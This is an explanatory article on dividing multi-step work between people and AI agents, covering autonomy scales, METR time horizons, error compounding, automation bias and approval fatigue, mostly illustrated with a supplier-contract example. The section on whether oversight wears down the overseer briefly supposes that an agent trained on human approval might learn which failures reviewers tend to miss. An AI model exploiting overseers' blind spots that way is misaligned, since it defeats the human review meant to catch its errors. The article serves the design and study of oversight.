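# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous AI operation for complex multi-step tasks

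## The ways of dividing work between a person and an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages, and chooses its next step based on the result of the last. A chatbot that only answers questions becomes an agent once a developer connects its language model to tools such as a file store, browser or mail account and lets it continue from one step to the next. People use agents for work with many dependent steps, such as tracking down a fault in a program or preparing a tender. A person can take part at every step, hand over the whole task and come back for the result, or do something in between. The choice affects the quality of the result, the time the work takes, how much damage a mistake can do before anyone notices, and whether the people involved keep or ever acquire the ability to do the job themselves.

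Work is human-in-the-loop when it cannot continue past certain points until a person contributes, decides or approves. In an autonomous run, an agent takes many steps with no person contributing or approving. One task can contain both. For example, an agent might work alone for an hour, stop for a person's decision, then continue alone.

### How an agent works

Suppose a purchasing manager at a furniture maker gives an agent the goal of renewing the contract with the firm's packaging supplier for one year, at no more than 3% above last year's price, and sending it to the supplier by Friday. The language model inside the agent first produces a plan, often a short list: find last year's contract, work out the price limit, draft the new text, check it, and send it. The model then selects an action, such as searching the contracts folder. Ordinary software runs the search and returns an observation,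 in this case a signed contract and a later amendment. The model uses the observation and everything that came before it to choose the next action. This cycle repeats, and the plan may change along the way, until the model's output marks the goal as met, the agent hands the case to a person, or the run hits a limit.

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the scaffold gives the model its tools and manages the interaction loop. In METR's tests, the agent works through many steps within limits on time and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

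Where a person enters the cycle depends more on how the scaffold is set up than on which model runs inside it. A few lines of code can hold every outgoing email until the manager approves it, or let them all through. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, varies this setup for each level of human authority: the agent's instructions, the channels open to the person, the conditions that trigger contact, and the person's authority over decisions and actions.

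Because each observation feeds the next action, an early mistake can affect everything after it. For example, an agent drafting a new contract might read the old signed one but skip its amendment. The old contract has a clause that renews it for three years at a time, which the firm fought to remove through the amendment. The agent's draft would then include that clause again, even though its first page states a one-year term. A verifier, which is an automatic check that shows the agent whether its work is right, could confirm that the price is under the limit, but nobody has written one to catch a forgotten amendment.

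### Four arrangements, from most to least human involvement

When the manager and the agent work turn by turn, they pass the contract back and forth. The agent shows her the two files and asks which to start from. She remembers the dispute and chooses the amendment. She decides the terms, rewrites a paragraph, and asks for another version of the delivery schedule. This takes up her afternoon, but she sees every intermediate product, so she can catch the mistake when the file list appears, before any drafting, and again when they reach the renewal clause.

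Step approval requires less of the person because the agent chooses the wording and the order of work. The agent proposes each action, such as opening a file, creating a document or sending a message to a particular address, and she allows or refuses it. Because she sees only these requests, some errors are easier to catch than others. She can easily spot a request to email the wrong company, but if the agent skips an amendment, it makes no request that she could refuse. Her best chance of catching the omission is at the last prompt, when the agent asks to send the draft and attaches it, provided she is still reading the prompts by then.

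Under supervision, the agent acts without asking while the manager watches a running log of its actions, perhaps with the draft beside it, and can interrupt. If she goes to lunch, the agent still sends the contract, whereas under step approval the work would stop until she returned. Supervision alone is therefore not human-in-the-loop, however attentive she is. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so she may not be able to keep up with the log. She has to catch any error before the agent sends the email, because interrupting afterward has no effect.

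Software can do some of the monitoring. For example, it might flag any contract term longer than a year and pass the case to a person. Handing a case from the agent to a person is called escalation, and the agent, the monitoring software or the person can start it.

In delegation with review of the finished result, the manager states the goal and comes back when the agent is done. By then the agent has chosen the source document, the wording and the timing. If the task ends with a draft, she reviews it before the supplier sees anything, but if it ends with sending, as it does here, the supplier may already have signed the contract when she reads it. In both cases the contract looks clean, and she has no sign that an amendment exists unless the agent lists the files it used and she compares them with the folder.

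A checkpoint is a point fixed in advance at which the agent stops for a person's review. Placing one just before the email is sent brings the manager back in for the one step she cannot undo, and the review takes her only a few minutes. The four arrangements are therefore ordered by human effort, but not necessarily by how much protection they give. Delegation with a well-placed checkpoint may well be safer than supervision by someone distracted by a meeting.

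### Scales of autonomy and involvement

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated levels of automation to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles long before language models existed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined that work by separating four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the contract task, the manager might let the agent find the documents and compute the price limit, choose the terms herself, and then let the agent send the result. A single autonomy rating would not show this division of work. Separating the functions also helps trace errors, because the skipped amendment is a failure in gathering information that causes harm only when the result is sent.

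Shao and colleagues (2025) built the Human Agency Scale for *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a study of what workers in the United States want from agents. The scale runs from H1, where the agent handles the task entirely on its own, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. They call H1 and H2 automation and H3 to H5 augmentation, so augmentation here describes who takes part in the task. Experimenters often use the word more narrowly, to mean that a person and an AI together get a better result than the person alone, which might not be true of a task at H4.

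*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The levels of the two scales correspond only roughly.

| Human Agency Scale | Nearest user role in Feng and colleagues | The supplier contract |
|---|---|---|
| H5: the task depends on continuous human involvement | Operator: directs all of the agent's actions | The manager dictates each clause; the agent types and files |
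| H4: the person leads, the agent assists | Operator or collaborator | The manager drafts; the agent finds files and checks figures |
| H3: equal partnership | Collaborator: plans and works jointly with the agent, and can take over at any point | The two pass the draft back and forth |
| H2: the agent works alone and asks at key points | Consultant (gives expertise and preferences) or approver (clears risky actions) | The agent asks about the price, or for leave to send |
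| H1: the agent works alone | Observer: reads the activity log and has an emergency off switch | The agent drafts and sends |

The scales are numbered in opposite directions. H1 means the agent works alone, while level 1 in Feng's scheme means the user is in full command. The term "consultant" also refers to the human in Feng's scheme but to the AI in the older scale of Morris and colleagues, where the AI speaks only when a person calls on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the older scale in its compendium of such schemes.

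Step approval does not exactly match any of Feng's roles, because their approver does not clear every action. The agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for something consequential, and the user may set those conditions beforehand. Even with fewer requests to review, Feng and colleagues say that how to prevent disengaged users and "meaningless approvals" is an open question. They class Devin, a commercial coding agent, as a system for approvers, and Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, as one for observers. *Defining AI Agents*, however, cites a taxonomy in which fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The disagreement is mostly about how to define full autonomy. One autonomy scale in the compendium reserves the term for a system able to perform all tasks without oversight or control, while Feng's observer level only requires that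 an agent plan and execute its own tasks without the user.

The 2025 scale rates how much human involvement a task requires, but the level may also depend on the user. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to nearly 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that 72% were at H4. They concluded that task type alone does not determine the level, because users shape it through how they prompt and follow up. Their data exclude Anthropic's agent products, so the percentage may not apply to agents. The conclusion about users probably does, since two managers can run the same contract through the same agent, one at H2 and the other at H4.

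### Stakes, social complexity and skill-building

Which arrangement suits a task depends on the task, and three features matter most.

Stakes combine reversibility, the people affected and the size of the harm. A high-stakes task is one whose errors are hard to undo or do serious harm to health, money, rights or safety. Shao, Zhao and colleagues turned much the same idea into a measure. They had a language model rate each conversation for irreversibility, for external visibility (private, internal to a team, or public) and for impact, and then sort it into one of four tiers:

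- ephemeral: private and fully reversible, with no lasting consequences
- operational: internal work with moderate stakes
- consequential: work that affects outsiders, is difficult to undo or carries high internal cost
- high stakes: irreversible work, or work with major public, financial or legal impact

The stakes of a task can jump from one step to the next, which is the case for putting a checkpoint at the jump. A contract draft in the manager's folder is operational at most. Once the draft is in the supplier's inbox, it is consequential, and perhaps worse if it hides a three-year commitment. On the researchers' index from 0 to 3, legal and financial guidance ranked highest of nine domains at 2.14 and academic coursework lowest at 1.06. The order is safer to rely on than the exact scores, because the researchers tuned the instructions for each rating on ten conversations. The model at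 first matched the human labels 56% of the time, and they revised the instructions until it matched them all on those same ten.

A task has social complexity when the result depends on another person's feelings, trust or hidden interests. For example, a supplier may be short of orders and ready to drop the price, or still annoyed about a late payment and likely to take a curt email badly. An agent can't find this in the contracts folder, and no verifier can score it. METR similarly says that success on its tests does not mean agents can take over whole jobs, because most jobs require dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can compute.

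In a skill-building task, the person doing the work is supposed to learn from it. When a firm gives the contract to a trainee buyer, it wants both a finished contract and a buyer who can write the next one. If the agent does the drafting, the firm may get only the contract. This differs from deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they leave its use to a machine, since the trainee hasn't gained the ability yet. As the coursework score shows, a task can build skill even when its stakes are low. A wrong answer in an exercise harms nobody, but handing the exercise to an agent can still defeat its purpose.

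### How long a task agents can complete

A long autonomous run is an option only for tasks that agents can finish by themselves. The usual measure of this ability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

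An AI system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating work cannot tell from the horizon which group their task belongs to. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found the doubling time steady to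 within 10% but calculated that systematic error in the human timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, but that was before it corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a newer measurement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for which METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's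 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, growth on automatically checkable tasks remained exponential, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Data from real work inside AI companies give shorter times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, double the share in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the companies' data as showing an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own upward adjustment) and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview at the same success rate on METR's chart. For a job like the supplier contract, which has no automatic check and involves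 another firm, the in-house numbers are probably the better guide, though they too come from technical work.

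## What theory predicts about errors, checking and attention

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because every step is a chance to make one. Simple arithmetic shows how many of these failures human review can prevent, and how heavily that number depends on the reviewer's attention, which psychologists were studying decades before language models existed.

### How errors add up over many steps

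Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step makes the task fail. The task then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of runs. To reach 90%, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Suppose a person reviews each step and repairs a share *d* of the errors before they affect anything else. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so the task succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))^*n*. For the same agent and 100-step task, a reviewer who repairs 80% of errors raises the success rate from 37% to 82%, while one who repairs 30% raises it only to 50%.

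Few people would sit through 100 reviews, and the formula doesn't really require them. If the agent stops for review every ten steps and the reviewer repairs 80% of the ten-step blocks that contain an error, the success rate is still 82%. A single review at the end that repairs 80% of failed runs gives 87%, because one repair fixes every error in the run. But the 87% figure assumes the reviewer is just as effective when checking a hundred times as much work at once, and errors like the skipped amendment are much harder to see in a finished text.

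Late review also wastes work. If nobody finds an error until the end of a run and the agent then has to start again, it takes 273 steps on average to deliver 100 good ones. If a check every ten steps finds every error and the agent redoes only the last ten steps, it takes 111. Some steps, such as emailing the supplier, can't be redone, so *d* is zero for them unless the review comes before the step.

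The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that agents don't correct themselves. A coding agent can run a test, read the error message and fix the fault. If it fixes half of its mistakes this way, a 100-step task succeeds 61% of the time without human review, and 90% of the time with a reviewer who fixes 80% of the remaining mistakes. The 90% figure may be too high, since the mistakes an agent misses may also be hard for a person to see.

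The formula also assumes that errors are independent, although one misunderstanding at the start can produce twenty wrong steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data, which found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% if they had been independent. This affects how much retrying a failed task helps. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts give at least one success 87.5% of the time. If the 50% is instead an average over tasks the agent always solves and tasks it never solves, three attempts still give 50%. When failures come from a misunderstanding, checking the agent's plan for five minutes may help more than checking its output for an hour.

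### The constant-hazard model

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a version of this arithmetic that needs no count of steps. It supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes are measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard. Under this assumption, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length. It is 0.5^(*t*/*h*) for a task of length *t*, where the half-life *h* is METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

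The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one free parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model on METR's chart, the curve predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR had measured 15.

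It does much worse on a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5. On its original set of tasks, METR put the 50% horizon at 289 minutes, so the 80% horizon should be 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Noise may explain part of the gap. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and METR (2026) said in a January note on the measure's limits that the error bars were usually about a factor of two in each direction and wider for Opus 4.5. But even the low end of that interval, 110 minutes, would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still above 27.

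By then Ord had other reasons to give up the constant hazard, having accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* a re-analysis that used the Weibull distribution. This distribution has an extra parameter, *k*, that determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when it is above 1. The estimates for agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. With *k* = 0.6, a 289-minute horizon at 50% success implies 44 minutes at 80%, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a *k* closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap, and was puzzled when the fit gave about the same value as for other agents.

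A falling hazard would be good for long autonomous runs, because an agent that got through the early part would be fairly safe afterward. Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing each minute on half its tasks and a constant 10% chance on the other half. The average starts at 5.5% per minute. After an hour, almost every surviving run is on an easier task, so the average is close to 1%, although no task has become safer. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

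Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. The pair does worse than that if the hazard falls and better if it rises. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. In the older dataset, all five of the strongest models showed a rising one, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. In the newer dataset, three of five did, but none of ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. A rising hazard could mean that mistakes pile up during a run, or that long tasks are harder per minute from the start. METR's data can't distinguish between these because they never include the same task at several lengths. Mistakes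 that pile up would call for closer review late in a run, and a falling hazard would call for it early, but the data don't yet support either rule for placing checkpoints.

Time horizons are also uncertain at success rates above 50%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length and got 80% horizons about ten times shorter for a randomly chosen task than for a typical one. In a comment on the post, a METR staff member compared 80% estimates for what was probably Opus 4.5: 5 minutes for Moss's random task, 42 for METR's method and 110 for Moss's typical task. The disagreement is worse at 99%, where, according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though both fit the data about equally well. High-stakes tasks need at least 99% reliability, so the time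 horizon is almost useless for judging how long an agent can safely run alone on them.

### When a reviewer lowers quality

So far the reviewer has only corrected errors. Real reviewers also change correct answers to wrong ones, and if the AI is accurate enough, these new errors can outweigh the corrections.

Suppose the AI gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and the reviewer makes 10% of the right answers wrong and corrects half of the wrong ones. The reviewer introduces nine errors and corrects five, leaving 86 right answers, four fewer than the AI would have had alone.

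In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, the reviewer spoils a share *s* of right answers and repairs a share *r* of wrong ones, the pair's accuracy is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*. Review improves on the AI only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *as*, or equivalently *r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

At 90% accuracy, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99%, the ratio has to be more than 99 to one. By the same condition, a reviewer stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches *r*/(*r* + *s*), which is 83% for the reviewer in the example. That reviewer would improve the results of an AI that was right 70% of the time but worsen those of one that was right 90% of the time. If an organisation upgrades its AI and leaves its review process alone, review can therefore start to add more errors than it fixes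 without the organisation noticing.

If a person would score 75% alone and the pair scores 86%, this is augmentation, because the pair outperforms the person. It falls short of synergy, which requires the pair to outperform the better of the two, in this case the AI.

The condition counts every error equally, but in many tasks some errors do more harm than others. In the example, the reviewer repairs five answers and spoils nine, so her review still reduces total harm if the errors she repairs are, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. A doctor who orders some unnecessary second tests but catches a missed cancer may lower the accuracy score and still improve the outcome. The harm from a reviewer's mistake also depends on what she can do when she doubts an answer. Under step approval, refusing a good action usually causes only a delay, because the agent can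 propose it again, but overwriting a correct figure in a report that then goes to a client introduces a new error.

### The cost of delegating

Accuracy is only part of the decision, since a person delegates mainly to save time. Delegating a task is worthwhile when

*S* + *W* + *C* + *cR* + *mH* < *J*

Here *S* is the time to specify the task, *W* the working time lost to waiting and *C* the time to check the result. The probability that the check finds a failure is *c*, and *R* is the time it then takes to redo the work. The probability that the check misses a failure is *m*, and *H* is the resulting harm, in the same units as the times. *J* is the time the person would spend working jointly with the AI, plus any harm expected from that.

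Suppose a purchasing manager can complete a supplier contract in 180 minutes by working turn by turn with the agent, with no serious risk of error. If she delegates it instead, she spends 20 minutes specifying the task, 10 waiting and 40 checking the result. The agent gets the contract wrong 30% of the time. Her check catches 80% of the wrong contracts, and she redoes those jointly with the agent, which adds an average of 43 minutes per delegated contract. Delegation therefore takes 113 minutes on average, which saves 67. But 6% of the contracts go out wrong, so delegation is worthwhile only if a wrong contract costs the firm less than the value of about 19 hours of her time. Being tied to a packaging supplier on bad terms for three more years would cost far more than that.

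A verifier changes several of these quantities. Suppose the firm has software that compares a new contract with every document in the supplier's folder and lists the differences. Checking now takes 10 minutes and finds 95% of failures. This brings the total to 91 minutes and leaves only 1.5% of contracts wrong, so the manager could accept harm of up to about 99 hours per wrong contract. If the agent can run the comparison itself, it can also redo failed drafts without her, which removes most of the time that redoing adds to the total. This helps explain why software development, with its test suites, suits autonomous runs better than most office work. The verifier protects only against the failures it tests for, so it would not catch an email that irritates the supplier.

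Reversibility lowers *H*, the harm from a mistake. If the contract stays in a folder until the manager signs it, that harm is mostly the time it takes to correct the mistake. She can often get this protection by splitting the task so that the agent drafts the contract alone and she sends it.

Knowledge that only the person holds favors working turn by turn. The manager can write down what she remembers of the dispute over the renewal clause, which makes *S* larger, or leave it out, which makes failure more likely. Often she can't write it down in advance, because she only remembers the dispute when she sees the clause. Working turn by turn lets her supply it when it becomes relevant, and on a task full of such details this can take less time than a complete briefing.

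Without a verifier, the best tasks to delegate are long enough to justify the time spent specifying and checking them, but short enough for the agent to finish. An agent with a constant hazard rate and a two-hour half-life, meaning it succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, would succeed at 92% of 15-minute tasks. Delegating such a short task may still save no time, because specifying and checking take a minimum amount of time however short the task is. The same agent would succeed at only 6% of eight-hour tasks.

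### Ironies of automation

The formulas treat the reviewer's ability as fixed, but in practice it depends on how much of the work the reviewer still does. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for pilots and operators of automated factories in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she argued that automation can make the human's job harder and more important at the same time. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves them with an arbitrary collection of tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate.

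One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. An operator who has spent months watching a process run itself is out of practice. Physical skills fade without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because people retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Yet a takeover usually comes when the process is behaving strangely and calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the first generation of automated plants was relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

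The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly gets no such time, and neither does a person whom an agent calls in after working for three hours. She can read the log, but she doesn't know which alternatives the agent rejected or why the files look as they do. If she has to answer within two minutes, she will barely have understood the question.

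The operator's other task is monitoring. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And when a company has installed a machine because it decides better or faster than the operator, he can't verify its decisions as it makes them, only judge whether they look acceptable.

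Like Mackworth's observers, the supervisor of a busy AI agent is watching for rare events, but the supervisor also has too much to read, because the log is full of harmless actions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, then makes approval the easy choice.

In the break-even condition, automation bias lowers both *r* and *s*. A reviewer who approves everything neither fixes errors nor introduces them, so the pair scores the same as the AI alone. In the earlier example that is 90%, higher than the 86% with a reviewer who tried to check the work. The harm is that the review wastes time and reassures others, who may drop their own checks because a person has signed off.

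A more accurate agent can produce worse results on long tasks if its reviewer becomes less attentive. For example, if an agent gets 99% of steps right and a reviewer repairs 80% of its errors, they succeed on 82% of 100-step tasks. If a new agent makes half as many errors, the reviewer may see so few that her attention drifts and she repairs only 30% of them. The success rate would then fall to 70%. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

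Her other remedies were modest. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If a person has to follow how a computer makes decisions, the computer must use a method and pace the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. More checking is not always better. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

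### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and take it further, claiming that overseeing agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person supervising an agent is usually also its user, who wants the job finished and so has a reason to keep approving. Before each approval, she has to remember the plan, understand the current state of the work and foresee what the next action will do, all from a stream of reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results that arrives faster than she can read it. After enough requests she stops paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. She also falls back on shortcuts. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said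 and that code which passed its tests was correct.

They argue that, over months, people who hand over the demanding parts of a task also lose skill, which a break doesn't restore the way it relieves fatigue. They get less practice in weighing evidence and noticing what looks wrong, and newcomers may never learn to do either.

Training may add a feedback loop to the problem Bainbridge described. Control systems in 1983 could make their operators less attentive, but they didn't learn from that inattention. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer less likely to look closely. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss.

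The evidence is uneven. Decades of work on vigilance and automation support the claim about attention, though most of it concerns machines other than AI agents. Much of the evidence for lasting cognitive loss comes from studies of chatbot users and from developers' accounts of their own boredom. One of those studies recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues present an argument but no experiment of their own that follows overseers of agents over time, and they describe the training loop as a possibility. Experiments on learning test the claim about skill more directly.

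Their remedies fall into six groups, and they recommend combining several.

| Remedy | Examples | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's; the agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential action | Anchoring on the agent's answer, automatic approval |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review of a whole batch of related changes; automatic checks beforehand | Fatigue from too many requests |
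| Behavioural monitoring | Records of review time and disagreement; known errors planted in the agent's output | Loss of attention that nobody notices |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in telling fluent output from correct output | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Tiredness |
| Role design | Expert reviewers who don't gain from approval and have no output targets | Incentives to approve |

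Planted errors are particularly useful because they measure the repair rate used in the formulas. If a reviewer finds six of 20 planted errors, her repair rate for errors of that kind is probably nearer 30% than 80%, and her manager can work out whether the review is worth doing. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Telling reviewers afterward which errors were planted might avoid this, but the two papers are in tension on this point. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may change how they work to improve their measured results. For example, a reviewer who knows that her manager times her can leave the window open longer.

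Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder, not that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they note that explanations can be wrong and can themselves anchor the reader, and that no interface fixes a job with too many hours of approving. Others expect better-aligned systems to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences can't substitute for oversight if people prefer fluent and agreeable output.

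### The case for rarer review

If frequent approvals wear people out, one response is to ask for fewer. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should match review to risk, judged by the effect on customers, the money involved, whether the action can be undone and how uncertain the agent is. A large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's review, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, against 20 to 25% for the AI's tokens. The figures cover only one kind of work, and Pan has an interest in the conclusion because MongoDB sells technology to companies that build such systems.

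The break-even arithmetic still supports the idea. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer who checks everything lowers accuracy to 86%. Software might sort the cases into an easy four-fifths, where the AI is right 98% of the time, and a hard fifth, where it is right 58% of the time. If the reviewer checks only the hard cases, and spoils and repairs answers at the same rates as before, overall accuracy rises to 93%, which is better than with full review or none. With fewer cases to check, she may also repair more than half of the errors.

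Mitchell and colleagues would accept most of this. Their list includes batched review and limits on what an agent may do alone, and both reduce interruptions. The disagreement is over whether better-targeted review is enough. A reviewer who sees only a few difficult cases a week gets little practice on ordinary ones and comes to each case without context, like Bainbridge's operator in a sudden takeover. People who review less often therefore need time to prepare and regular manual work, which take up part of the time saved.

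The sorting can also fail. An agent that overlooked a contract amendment has no reason to be uncertain about its draft, so a rule that sends the manager only uncertain cases will never send her this one. In the example, 1.6% of all answers are wrong and never reach the reviewer. To find out whether the true figure is 1.6% or 6%, a company has to check at least a random sample of the cases its software marked as safe. The sample also gives the reviewer some ordinary work to practise on. Sampling isn't enough for actions that nobody can undo, so a person has to check each of those before it happens, even when the agent is sure.

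## Experiments on high-stakes judgement, chiefly in medicine

Researchers test whether human reviewers correct more AI answers than they make worse by giving the same task to people, to an AI, and to people who can see the AI's output, then comparing the three scores. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023, including only those that reported all three scores. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. It allows studies with different measures, such as diagnostic accuracy and writing quality, to be compared on the same scale.

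On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone (95% interval for the loss: 0.07 to 0.39). The typical experiment therefore found augmentation (a gain over people alone) but not synergy (a gain over the better of the two). An organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to use the stronger performer alone.

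### Why it matters who is stronger

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which matters because a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of the systems.

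In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time both on fake hotel reviews and on photographs of birds. People judging the reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People judging the birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To break even when the AI is 73% accurate, a reviewer must be 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The people judging birds must have comfortably exceeded that ratio, because reaching 90% required them to correct at least 63% of the AI's errors.

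The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.27). When people created something open-ended, the combination did better (+0.19). That gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in, which the AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

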